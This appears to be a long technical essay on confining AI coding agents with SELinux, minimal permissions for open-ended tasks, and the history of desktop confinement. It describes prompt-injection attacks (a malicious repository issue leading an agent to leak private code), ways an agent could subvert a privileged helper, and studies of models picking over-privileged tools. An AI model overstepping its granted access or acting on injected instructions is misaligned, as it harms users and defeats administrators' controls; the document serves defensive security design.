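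A better approach is to give the helper its own repository. The agent packs its commits into a single file, which Git calls a bundle, and passes the open file to the helper. The helper imports the commits into its own repository, whose settings the agent cannot write, and pushes from there. Git's documentation describes cloning a repository with untrusted content as generally safe because a clone copies neither configuration nor hooks, and a bundle contains neither. Passing an open file also follows Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, since the helper never opens a path that the agent has chosen. The agent can still exploit a bug in the code that reads bundles, and the helper cannot check whether the commits are any good.

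### Scripts and interpreters

A transition depends on which file the kernel executes, and for a script, that file may be the interpreter. Suppose the push helper is a shell script. If the agent runs it by its path, the kernel uses the script's label, `push_exec_t`, and moves the process to `push_t`. If the agent runs `sh push-helper`, the kernel executes only the shell, just as it executes only Python for `python3 test.py`, so the process stays in `agent_t`.

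Chromium's *SELinux in ChromeOS* tells developers to start complex service scripts by path rather than by passing them to `/bin/sh`, because the kernel cannot identify which script is running when it is started through `/bin/sh`. Scripts started that way all share one domain, so a permission that one of them needs, such as loading a kernel module, would go to all of them.

For the push helper, the difference is harmless, because a copy of the script running in `agent_t` cannot read the key. It matters more when a transition should reduce permissions. Suppose the administrator adds a transition from `agent_t` to a narrower domain, `test_t`, for executable files in the project, so that the agent's tests run without network access. The agent can still run `python3 test.py` instead of executing the file directly, and the test then keeps the network access of `agent_t`. Likewise, if the agent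 program is a JavaScript file and the user starts it with `node agent.js`, it runs in `user_t` rather than `agent_t`.

The administrator could attach the transition to the interpreter, so that Python always enters `test_t` when the agent starts it. But this would also block network access for Python programs that need it, such as the package installer. The administrator would also have to attach the transition to shells, Perl and build tools such as `make`, all of which can run commands from a file. Making an interpreter an entry point to `push_t` would be far worse, because any script could then read the key.

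Linux interpreters can now check whether the kernel would allow a script to run as a program. Linus Torvalds merged this feature in January 2025, according to the *History log* of its documentation page. According to *Executability check* in the Linux kernel documentation, the aim is for `./script.sh` and `sh script.sh` to lead to the same result. An interpreter passes the open script to the kernel with a flag called `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, and the kernel returns the answer without running anything. Under one process setting, interpreters should refuse scripts that fail the check. Under another, they should refuse code given directly on the command line, as in `python3 -c`.

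The kernel cannot force an interpreter to check whether a script is allowed to run, or to act on the result. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list Python, Perl and Bash among the programs that would need changes. A script can also change after the check, a gap that a 2025 kernel proposal, *Add O_DENY_WRITE*, aimed to close. Even with full support, the check only allows or refuses a script and does not move it to another domain. It suits systems that run only vetted code, whereas a coding agent runs code it has just written.

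### Programs that the agent writes

Type enforcement still limits programs the agent writes, even if nobody has reviewed them. A new program in the project has the type `project_t`, and the agent cannot relabel it `push_exec_t`, so it cannot use the program to enter `push_t`. If the administrator lets `agent_t` execute project files without a transition, compiled programs run in `agent_t`, as Python scripts already do. They then have the same permissions as the agent, including permission to run the push helper.

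The policy can no longer distinguish between these programs. `passwd` can have a narrow domain because its job is known in advance and its file rarely changes. An agent might write a code formatter, a database migration and a download script within an hour, and all three would run in `agent_t`. That domain therefore needs the combined permissions of all three, so the formatter gets network access it doesn't need.

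The confinement also ends when somebody else runs the code. If the user runs the project's tests from their own shell, the tests run in `user_t` and can read the private keys. A line that prompt injection added to a test may therefore fail harmlessly in the agent's session but succeed in the user's. Git's configuration creates the same risk. *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, a message to Git's developers, describes a shared repository where the least privileged person who can write those files can run commands as the most privileged person working there. The user can reduce the risk by running the project's code through a launcher that enters `agent_t`, and by not running Git commands from their own shell in a repository whose configuration the agent can change.

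### Transitions under no_new_privs

Domain transitions can conflict with `no_new_privs`, a protective flag that sandboxes commonly use. Once a process sets this flag on itself, `execve` cannot give it privileges it did not already have. Programs with the setuid bit, for example, no longer run as root. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that any process may set the flag, that its children inherit it, and that no process can remove it.

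Sandboxes that run without administrator rights set the `no_new_privs` flag because the kernel requires it. Many use seccomp, a Linux mechanism that filters a process's system calls. The filter stays in place when the process executes another program, so without the flag, an ordinary user could install a filter that made a setuid program misbehave while running as root. Landlock also requires the flag.

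The `no_new_privs` flag can block both transitions in the example. By default, if the flag prevents a transition, SELinux tries to run the new program in the old domain. The push helper would then run in `agent_t`, where it cannot read the key. Under the example policy it does not start at all, because `agent_t` lacks `execute_no_trans` on `push_exec_t`. The failure is more dangerous when a sandbox sets the flag before starting the agent. If `user_t` may run the agent program without a transition, the agent stays in `user_t`, and adding the sandbox removes the confinement that `agent_t` provided. The kernel documentation warns that setting the flag too early in a launcher may cause this kind of problem.

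For several years, SELinux made an exception only for bounded domains. A `typebounds` declaration names a parent domain and a child domain, and the child may have no permission that the parent lacks:

*A(child, t, c)* ⊆ *A(parent, t, c)* for every type *t* and class *c*.

A transition from a parent to its bounded child cannot add permissions, so it is compatible with `no_new_privs`. The shell could start the agent this way, because `agent_t` should have fewer permissions than `user_t`. The administrator would have to give `user_t` every permission in the agent's row, including `entrypoint` on the agent program. The agent cannot start the push helper this way, because `push_t` may read the key, which `agent_t` may not read. Making `push_t` a bounded child of `agent_t` would require letting the agent read the key.

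Smalley (2017), in the kernel patch *Generalize support for NNP/nosuid SELinux domain transitions*, makes this argument for system services. Systemd had begun to set `no_new_privs` for many of them, which broke their transitions, and software packagers were turning off the systemd protections to keep SELinux working. Bounded domains were impractical because each parent would need all the permissions of its descendants, through the entire chain of transitions. Smalley argued that this would undermine least privilege, and added a permission that allows a particular transition under the flag:

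```
policycap nnp_nosuid_transition;
allow agent_t push_t:process2 nnp_transition;
```

The first line turns the feature on for the whole policy. Without it, only bounded transitions work under the flag, as Vrabec (2017) noted in a request to add the feature to Red Hat's Linux. The second line allows the move from `agent_t` to `push_t`, which still needs the three usual permissions.

ChromeOS developers had to work around the older behaviour. ChromeOS starts many services through minijail, a program that applies restrictions and then executes the service. According to Chromium, installing a seccomp filter requires either a powerful administrator permission or `no_new_privs`, and before Linux 4.14 the flag blocked transitions to arbitrary domains. The workaround runs minijail twice. The outer copy applies most of the restrictions and starts the inner copy. When the inner copy executes the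 service, the process changes domain, and code that minijail has loaded into the service then sets the flag and installs the filter. A launcher for the coding agent could likewise enter `agent_t` first and set `no_new_privs` afterwards. This doesn't help with the push helper, because it starts when the flag is already set.

Granting `nnp_transition` to the agent is risky. Smalley warns that the old domain could subvert the new one by installing a seccomp filter before `execve`. A filter can make a system call appear to succeed without carrying it out. Suppose the push helper changes to its own repository's directory before it runs Git, and the agent's filter fakes that change. Git then runs in the agent's project, reads the agent's `.git/config`, and may run a command from it with access to the key.

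The administrator can avoid this by running the helper as a separate service, which systemd starts before the agent needs it. The agent sends the branch name and the bundle over a local socket, much as some agent products send requests through a proxy that holds the credential. The service inherits no environment, filters or flags from the agent, and the policy only has to let `agent_t` connect to the service's socket. The service still has to check the branch name and bundle as carefully as the wrapper would.

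## Why is it hard to define minimal permissions for an open-ended task?

Unlike the push helper, which has one fixed job, the agent has a different job with each request. An administrator who wants to grant only what the agent needs must decide what counts as a need when nobody knows how the agent will do the work.

### Sufficient sets of permissions

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, treat a permission as a pair: an operation and the resource it acts on. In these terms, each way *w* of completing a task uses some set of pairs, *U(w)*. A grant *G* is also a set of pairs, and the agent can complete the task in way *w* only if

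*U(w)* ⊆ *G*.

Suppose the administrator fixes *G* beforehand, and the agent then picks one of the ways *w₁*, …, *wₙ* without regard to *G*. To be sure that the task succeeds, *G* must cover all of them:

*U(w₁)* ∪ … ∪ *U(wₙ)* ⊆ *G*.

An agent that tries another approach after a refusal can complete the task with fewer permissions. For that agent, *G* is sufficient if it covers at least one approach that the agent will find, and minimal if removing any pair would make it insufficient.

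A task can have several minimal sets of permissions, even of the same size. For example, Git can push over SSH with a private key or over HTTPS with an access token. In simplified form, the SSH route requires permission to read the key and connect to port 22, while the HTTPS route requires permission to read the token and connect to port 443. These sets are the same size and have no permissions in common, so both fit Saltzer and Schroeder's "least set of privileges". The administrator can allow one route and hope that the agent finds it, or grant all four permissions and leave two unused.

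The number of pairs is also a poor measure of how much privilege a grant confers. Permission to read forty source files counts as forty pairs and permission to read a private key counts as one, but access to the key is usually more dangerous. Choosing the least grant therefore requires ranking grants by harm, and some are hard to rank. For example, it isn't obvious whether a token that covers every repository for a week confers more privilege than a key that covers one repository for years.

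Granting an agent every route to a goal is risky, because agents do not reliably take the least powerful one. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. Six models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of the tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The researchers also made the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors. GPT-5.2 then started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Switching after two failures is easier to defend than starting with the more powerful tool, but the permissions an agent uses evidently depend on whether other tools have just failed.

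Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and found that labeling tools with their privileges cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to over-privileged tools until the agent had tried the standard ones.

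### The cost of over-grants and under-grants

A fixed set of permissions can quickly go wrong. Suppose a task might need any of ten resources, such as a package index, a second project or a test database. The task needs each one with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and fails if the agent lacks any that it needs.

If each of ten permissions has an independent 20% chance of being needed, a task needs two on average, and an administrator who grants all ten leaves an average of eight unused. If the administrator grants none, the task can finish only if it needs none, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. Granting five raises the chance to 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, although four of those five go unused on average, and granting nine raises it to 80%.

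In practice, a task's needs are rarely independent. A task that needs the test database probably also needs its password and its network port. The table compares independent needs with two extreme alternatives. In one, a task needs either all ten resources or none. In the other, it needs exactly two, and every pair is equally likely. The chance of needing any particular resource is 0.2 in all three cases.

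| Resources granted | Task finishes: independent needs | Task finishes: all ten or none | Task finishes: exactly two | Granted but unused, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 80% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 80% | 22.2% | 4 |
| 8 | 64% | 80% | 62.2% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8 |

If tasks need either all of a group of permissions or none of it, granting half the group is useless, so the administrator should grant all of it or none. If each task needs a different pair of permissions, a partial grant does worse than it would if the needs were independent.

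Minimal permissions are much easier to choose when we know which resources a task is likely to need. Suppose a task needs two of the resources with probability 0.9 each and the other eight with probability 0.025 each. It still needs two on average, but granting only the two likely ones lets it finish 81.7% of the time, with an average of 0.2 granted resources unused. For many coding tasks, a compiler is one of the likely resources. It is harder to decide whether to grant resources that most tasks never use but a few require.

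The right choice also depends on what each mistake costs. If an over-grant costs *a* and an under-grant costs *b*, granting a resource that the task needs with probability *p* is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*.

If the probability *p* that a task needs a permission is 0.2, granting it is justified only when wrongly withholding it would do more than four times as much harm as wrongly granting it. This rule assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harms from separate mistakes, which is false when permissions are dangerous in combination.

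Permissions tend to widen because people notice a missing permission sooner than an unnecessary one. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that run on the code-hosting service, which found that 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. These workflows are mostly fixed scripts, so somebody could have worked out their needs in advance. Even a diligent administrator cannot fully do that for an agent. Researchers can make the opposite mistake by counting only the attacks that a restriction stops. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users.

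### Why an agent cannot declare its permissions like a phone app

On Android, an app's developer selects the permissions the app needs from a list the operating system offers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because an app generally has a fixed set of tasks. The developer knows these tasks, and an analyst can inspect the code to check whether each permission is necessary. An agent has no fixed set of tasks and no fixed program to inspect, because it in effect writes a new program for each request.

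In one example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no access to anything else in GitLab or the browser session. Nobody could have written this rule before the user made the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read the discussion but no longer needs to write.

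A company writes the coding agent's program and could declare what the program itself needs, such as its settings file and a connection to the model, so Christodorescu and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that an agent has no developer. But a declaration that covered every task a user might request would be very broad. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with a common type of access token. It can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues, but the user's next task may be to fix a build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository.

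Permissions can be declared more narrowly for skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that skills could declare permissions, but warns that users tend to approve too much, as they do on phones. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) also found that people keep this habit with agents. A skill is still too coarse a unit because, as *SkillScope* (2026) points out, the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another.

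*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion because each task arrives as text. Organisations could never recalculate an employee's permissions for every piece of work, but software can read an agent's task and compute its permissions when assigning it. This is a good way to handle tasks that aren't known in advance. It works best when the text determines which permissions the task needs, as "comment on issue 745" nearly does, unlike "fix the failing test".

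### Needs that appear during the work

Suppose the coding agent runs the failing test and finds that a shared library returns the wrong date. The library's source code is in a neighbouring project that the user never mentioned. The agent learned this from the test's output and could not have learned it by reading the request more carefully.

The number of files a fix will change is also uncertain. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that reference solutions to coding tasks change an average of 1.20 files in SWE-bench Verified, 5.44 in a sample from SWE-Bench Pro and 7.24 in a sample from DeepSWE. An average of 1.20 means at least 80% of the solutions change a single file, so permission to edit one file would often be enough for the easiest set, if the administrator knew which file. The harder tasks would need a longer list of files. These counts exclude the files an agent has to read to find the ones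 it should change.

Security tests can miss this problem if they use tasks that an agent can plan from the start. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, require an agent to revise its plan as it learns more. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such revision. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 53.33% of them without any defence. With a defence that selected the permitted tools at the start, it completed 8.33%, because the selection often left out tools that became necessary later. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate fell from 51.67% to 1.67%. The researchers designed the tasks to expose this weakness, so the drop would probably be smaller in everyday work, but such a large drop in both models suggests that the problem is not specific to one.

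*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's permissions adjust as the task evolves, and that any increase require explicit authorisation. Someone or something must then decide whether the task really requires the new access, and the evidence often comes from text that a stranger wrote. Suppose the test's output includes an instruction to install a missing package from an unfamiliar address. This could be ordinary installation advice or a prompt injection, and the agent would ask for the same access in both cases.

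An agent that refused to act on any instruction it came across would be safe but much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the difference between a helpful instruction and a harmful one depends on where it came from and how much it changes the task. They add that clearing the agent's context before recalculating its permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. They leave open how to extend permissions safely while the context contains untrusted text.

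### Ambiguous requests and different routes

"Fix the failing test" can mean correcting the code or correcting the test, so making the test files read-only could block what the user wanted. "Push the change" could mean pushing to the team's main branch or to a new branch for review.

*SkillScope* calls an action over-privileged if the task does not require it or the request does not authorise it. An action can help complete the task and still be unauthorised. When the code server rejected the coding agent's push, the agent needed some other credential to finish, but the request did not authorise it to borrow a colleague's token. The formal definition should therefore include only the ways of completing a task that the user would accept, and users seldom spell these out.

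Vague requests can also make prompt injection harder to stop. In the coding and shopping tasks of *AutoDojo* (2026), defences were less effective when the user left the choice of action open than when the user fully specified the request. The everyday-life tasks did not show this difference, apparently because the agent behaved in much the same way however specific the request was.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that clarifying instructions improved reliability, but that agents could still follow different plans when they repeated a well-specified task. The coding agent might fix the date bug by editing one function in one run and by upgrading the library in the next. Only the second run needs access to the package index. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers repeated each task ten times on each version of a codebase. The same prompt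 led to "wildly different footprints", and the number of files read varied even more than the amount of text the model processed.

Other evidence suggests that the kinds of action agents take are more stable than this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Order makes no difference to a fixed grant, so this consistency helps an administrator decide which operations to allow. It helps less with deciding which files to allow, since two runs can read different files. Order does matter when permissions lapse after use or are withheld until a condition is met. For example, a system that withholds the push credential until the tests pass will obstruct an agent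 that pushes a draft branch first.

The agent's route can vary between runs, which also limits what an administrator can learn by watching it. If the agent needs the package index in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five recorded runs will use it.

### Permissions that contain many others

An agent product may present "run shell commands" as a single tool. Under the example policy, ordinary commands run in `agent_t`, so this tool gives the agent almost everything that domain allows. The agent needs a shell to run the tests, and a shell that can start the test runner can usually start other programs too.

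A browser gives an agent even broader access, because websites, rather than the kernel, control its most important permissions. To read the log of a failed build on the code server's website, the agent needs a browser where the user is logged in. With the same session, it might also be able to delete the repository or add an attacker's key to the user's account. The kernel handles all three actions as encrypted data on a connection to port 443, so a kernel rule cannot separate them. A rule about clicks would not help either, because the effect of a click depends on the page. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss a system that applies rules to the HTTP requests a browser sends to a website, where deleting a repository looks different from reading a log, but these rules depend on information from the website's developers.

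Harmful and useful actions can look alike even with a much narrower tool. An ordinary push adds the agent's commits to a branch, but a forced push can replace a colleague's commits with the agent's. Both use the same key, server and kinds of system call, so SELinux can't allow one and deny the other. The push helper or the code server has to make that distinction.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* defines least privilege for agents at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the tool receives, how much data returns to the model, and what authority passes to a sub-agent. A grant can be minimal at one level and excessive at another. For example, an agent might have only the push tool but be free to push to any repository.

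### Are coarse limits enough?

A practical administrator might say that the exact minimal set of permissions doesn't matter, because most of the harm an agent could do on a workstation involves a few resources, such as private keys, browser logins, mail and the shell's start-up file. The administrator can deny access to those and allow access to the project and the development tools, without worrying about how many source files the agent reads.

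This advice is sound, within limits. Fixing a test does not require the user's mail, so denying access to it does not hinder the work. For harmless resources, the loss *a* from an over-grant is close to zero, so the earlier rule favours granting access even if the task probably won't need it. An administrator who follows this advice removes much of the agent's excess access without predicting the steps it will take.

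Coarse limits are less effective for resources that are both dangerous and sometimes necessary. A coding agent may need network access because some tests download packages, but an attacker can use the same access to receive stolen data. The agent also has to read the source code, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Other secrets turn up in unexpected places, such as a database password in the project's settings file.

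A list of dangerous resources also misses dangerous combinations of permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Reading public issues, reading the user's own code and writing to a public repository are all normal work for a coding agent. The danger came from combining access to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally, which is known as the "lethal trifecta". A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented the attack, but the user's next task might have needed broader access.

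Withdrawing each permission after use does not fully solve this. If the agent reads private code and then loses access to it, the code is still in the model's context, and the agent can publish it later. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore propose that a session's restrictions depend on every permission the agent has held since the session began, including those that have expired.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

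Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is necessary for agents but not sufficient. Reviewers usually examine permissions one at a time, so they can miss two sources of risk. First, an agent that can't read sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. Second, an agent may influence other agents, so its reach depends on their permissions as well as its own.

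Suppose the coding agent can write to a project but can't publish it, and a separate release agent reads the project and publishes new versions to customers. Each agent's permissions look reasonable for its own job. But the coding agent can write code or text that the release agent acts on, so a prompt injection in a bug report could end up affecting customers.

Parisel proposes a way to screen for such cases. The company arranges its resources in a tree, with broad divisions near the root and individual resources at the ends. The distance between actions on two different resources is

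*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Actions in distant parts of the company therefore score higher. In Parisel's invented company, finance and engineering belong to the same division, at depth 1. With *F* = 1.75, an action in one and an action in the other are 0.21875 apart. For resources that share only the root, the figure is 0.875.

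One agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The analysis keeps only the links where the distance between the agents' relevant actions reaches a threshold. An agent's effective autonomy is then the set of its own actions together with those of every agent it can reach through these links. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

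- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions that are further apart than a set limit.
- The policy explicitly allows every link.
- No link lets agents get round an approval or a required separation between parts of the company.

In one of Parisel's cases, a requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue, and a deciding agent reads it and can give the requesting agent access to a restricted release. Both agents stay within the distance limit of 0.5, and neither has an obviously excessive permission. But the requesting agent controls the evidence its own approval depends on, so the third condition flags the pair.

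The underlying problem is old. The release agent in the example is a confused deputy, and organisations have long required one person to request a payment and another to approve it. Parisel adds a systematic way to look for such problems among many agents, but the method has not yet been tested empirically. It deliberately overestimates influence by counting every action of every agent within reach and treating every message channel as two-way. In a company where most agents share a repository, it could flag so many links that reviewers would stop reading the warnings. It also ignores the order of events and assigns a distance of zero between reading a resource and deleting it. The reported GitHub attack is better evidence that combinations matter than the formula is.

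What counts as "least" also depends on how permissions combine. If harm depends on which permissions an agent has together, an administrator can't find the safest grant by scoring each permission separately and choosing the set with the lowest total. Sometimes every grant that is sufficient for the task includes the dangerous combination. For example, a single coding agent that must read a stranger's bug report, work on private source code and push the result needs all three permissions.

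## Why has SELinux left most desktop applications unconfined?

Like AI agents, office suites and browsers are hard to confine because the access they need depends on what the user does with them. In 2004 the developers of Fedora, the community Linux distribution on which Red Hat bases its commercial one, tried to cover the whole system with SELinux policy, including desktop applications. They abandoned the attempt within months. Most desktop applications on Fedora and Red Hat systems still run with almost no SELinux restrictions by default.

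### From a strict policy to a targeted one

The first attempt used a strict policy from the NSA, under which every process needed rules for whatever it did. Fedora's developers tried it in the second test release of Fedora Core 2, but a high percentage of them turned SELinux off, as the Red Hat developer Walters later admitted in *please try SELinux again* (2004). By 28 April 2004, SELinux was off by default (Smalley, *Announcing the third test release of Fedora Core 2*, 2004). People who wanted it in the finished version had to enable it with a boot parameter during installation, according to Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux*.

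In *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, a message to Fedora users, Dan Walsh (2004) gave two reasons for the retreat. Testing had exposed hundreds of problems in the policy, and users who customised their systems in unexpected ways kept running into conflicts with it. The developers could fix the first kind of problem, but not the second. Fedora conceded in its FAQ, quoted in *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (Edge, 2004), that any installation other than the default would need local expertise.

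Walsh's message of 20 September 2004 described the replacement, a targeted policy that confines chosen services and leaves everything else unconfined. At first it covered nine services, including the web server, the name server and the program that sets the clock. Fedora Core 3, released by mid-November 2004, turned this policy on by default.

Everything else ran in the `unconfined_t` domain. SELinux still checks processes in this domain, but the policy allows them nearly everything, so ordinary file permissions are the main limit. A process can leave `unconfined_t` through a domain transition, such as the one that moved the name server into `named_t` when the system started it. If the web server stopped working under its policy, an administrator could switch off the web server's transition and run it unconfined while the other services kept their protection. Under the strict policy, frustrated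 developers had switched off SELinux altogether.

All users, including administrators, still start out as unconfined SELinux users in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, according to Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users*. A coding agent that has no policy of its own and is started from such a user's shell therefore runs in `unconfined_t` and can read the user's private keys. Administrators can assign people to confined SELinux users instead. Red Hat's *Confining Users* explains that, depending on the SELinux user, those people may be unable to use the network, the graphical desktop or `sudo`, the command for acting as administrator.

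### Why a web server suits a fixed policy

A web server reads pages from one directory and settings from another, writes logs to a third, and listens on a few known ports. The distribution chooses those locations when it packages the server. Visitors have no legitimate reason to request a letter from someone's home directory. The server's job stays the same from day to day, so a policy that fits it now should keep working.

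Writing the policy is still laborious. Edge looked at the rules for `ntpd`, which keeps a computer's clock accurate, and found the detail "rather eye opening" for such a simple program. The rules included access to the file that records the clock's drift rate, the network port, the source of random numbers and the right to change the program's priority. But one expert can write the policy once for every machine that runs `ntpd`.

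A fixed policy suits even a web server less well if the server runs other people's programs. A reader of Edge's article pointed out that PHP web applications usually ran inside the server's process, so SELinux put them all in the same domain. The coding agent's Python scripts share `agent_t` for a similar reason.

### Files anywhere in the home directory

Users expect Firefox to upload and download files anywhere, according to Red Hat's *Why doesn't SELinux confine desktop applications*. Even the `.ssh` directory is hard to block, because a user may connect to a server through a web page that needs a key stored there. A policy can allow or deny access to a type of file, but it cannot specify "the file that the user has just picked".

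SELinux types in home directories are usually very coarse, so an application with access to one document tends to have access to almost all of them (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011, *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*). More precise labels would help only a little. An administrator could define one type for financial records and another for letters, but somebody would have to label each new file correctly, and the office suite would still need access to both types.

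The right permissions can also depend on where a document came from. In *Cool things with SELinux... Introducing sandbox -X*, Walsh (2009) wanted OpenOffice to have access to his whole home directory when he launched it from the start menu. When Firefox launched it to show an untrusted document, he wanted it to be able only to display, print or email that document. Domain transitions could separate these cases if Firefox had its own domain. But if the user saves the untrusted document and later opens it from the file manager, OpenOffice runs with full access.

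### A shared display and shared message buses

According to Red Hat, SELinux has left most desktop applications unconfined because all applications need full access to the X server. Most Linux desktops of the time used this program to draw every application's windows and deliver keyboard and mouse input. An application with full access to it can record what the user types into other windows, including passwords, without opening any files.

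Applications also send requests to each other and to system services over D-Bus, a message bus, and they share memory and a password store called the keyring. If a policy denies the browser access to private keys but lets it message an unconfined program that opens files on request, the browser could get the keys through that program, making it a confused deputy. Blocking the messages would prevent this, but Walsh found that locking down such channels usually broke applications or made them worse to use.

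Confining applications one at a time is therefore hard. In *The concept of unconfined_t*, a discussion on Fedora's SELinux mailing list, Grift (2010) explained that if only Firefox gets its own domain, the programs it talks to stay in the user's domain, which must hold the permissions for all of them. For instance, a Bluetooth applet needs access to the wireless device, so everything else in the user's domain gets access too.

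Grift started with a minimal desktop, confined every part of it, and only then added applications. It worked for him. His system had 705 domains, and by his count only about 14 could read the keyring's files by default. This is good evidence that type enforcement can express a confined desktop. But the policy was hard to maintain. Grift called it "bug ridden" and warned that small changes to Fedora's software could break the whole system. He also thought that most Fedora users did not want to be confined.

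### Shells, helpers and plug-ins

*Confining OpenOffice.org* (Kasprzak, 2010) had a much smaller goal, which was to convert untrusted documents to PDF or HTML without giving OpenOffice full access to the machine. Kasprzak found that OpenOffice consisted of scripts, programs and libraries that started one another, sometimes through a shell, so its SELinux domain had to allow a shell. Its parts communicated through pipes, socket pairs and a named socket in `/tmp`. Some temporary files ended up in the home directory or `/tmp` despite the setting meant to control their location, and OpenOffice tried to execute a few of them.

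If a domain may both write and execute its temporary files, an attacker who takes over OpenOffice can run new programs in that domain. One reader replied that a shell was no problem because the shell could stay in the same confined domain. The reader was right about the file rules, but Kasprzak still preferred a domain that needed no other program, and a shell does give an attacker more capabilities.

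By the next day he had almost finished and had moved on to elinks, a text-only browser he used to convert local HTML files to plain text. Elinks created a network socket but never connected it, and it crashed when he denied the socket. Converting local files doesn't require a socket, so a policy based only on the task would have given elinks too little access to run.

Kasprzak came close because he was confining one job, document conversion, rather than a whole office suite. His OpenOffice ran without a graphical interface. That policy could not have served someone who uses the same program to write letters, edit a colleague's spreadsheet and insert holiday photographs.

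Red Hat confined browser plug-ins such as Flash because they had a narrower job than the browser that loaded them. Some plug-ins still needed more access, so the SELinux policy had switches to relax the confinement, including ones for GPS devices, remote desktops and the BlueJeans video-conferencing service.

Firefox itself was still running in `unconfined_t` in August 2015. Attackers were then exploiting a flaw in its built-in PDF reader to read arbitrary files, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2015-4495* (2015). When a Fedora user asked whether SELinux would have helped, Vrabec (2015), in *Would selinux have provided protection against this firefox exploit?*, agreed with an earlier reply that it would not, unless the user was confined or had put Firefox in a sandbox.

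### The sandbox command

Red Hat already had such a sandbox. In May 2009 Walsh and his colleague Eric Paris had released the `sandbox` command for programs that read input and write output. The confined program could use only the files its caller had already opened. According to Linux Magazine's *SELinux Sandbox for Untrusted Programs*, Walsh left out graphical applications because they wrote throughout the home directory and `/tmp` and needed the X server. In September he added the `-X` option, which gave them a substitute home directory, `/tmp` and X server.

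Suppose a user types `sandbox -X evince report.pdf` to view a suspicious document:

1. The command creates an empty home directory and an empty `/tmp`. It labels both with the type `sandbox_x_file_t` and a random pair of categories.
2. It copies `report.pdf` into the new home directory.
3. A helper program mounts the new directories over the real ones, but only for the processes in the sandbox.
4. A second X server starts inside a window on the user's desktop, so the viewer never talks to the real one.
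5. The viewer runs in the domain `sandbox_x_client_t` with the same categories as its files. It can reach printers, but hardly anything else on the network.
6. When the user closes the viewer, the command deletes both directories.

A malicious PDF that takes over the viewer has access to a home directory containing only one document. It cannot record keystrokes from other windows or read the files of another sandbox, which should have different categories. For Firefox, the user can select the `sandbox_web_t` domain, which also allows web connections. The sandbox does not protect against kernel flaws, as readers pointed out in comments on LWN's *Walsh* (2009), a news item about the command.

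Walsh listed several drawbacks. The window could not be resized, and copy and paste did not work, though he added that this was "kind of the idea". Editing was awkward because changes disappeared with the temporary home directory. The current manual page, *sandbox(8)*, shows how to keep a directory between sessions for an office suite, but the user still has to decide which files to bring in before starting. A user who later wants to add a photograph to a letter will find an empty directory in the "Open" menu.

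Grift liked the tool but objected that users had to choose to run it, so it protects only people who suspect a document before they open it. It also depended heavily on the X server. Red Hat's *sandbox -X stopped working under Wayland on Fedora 37* reports that the tool failed under Wayland, the newer display system, and support for Wayland arrived only with version 10 of Red Hat's Linux.

### Confining a program by what it is for

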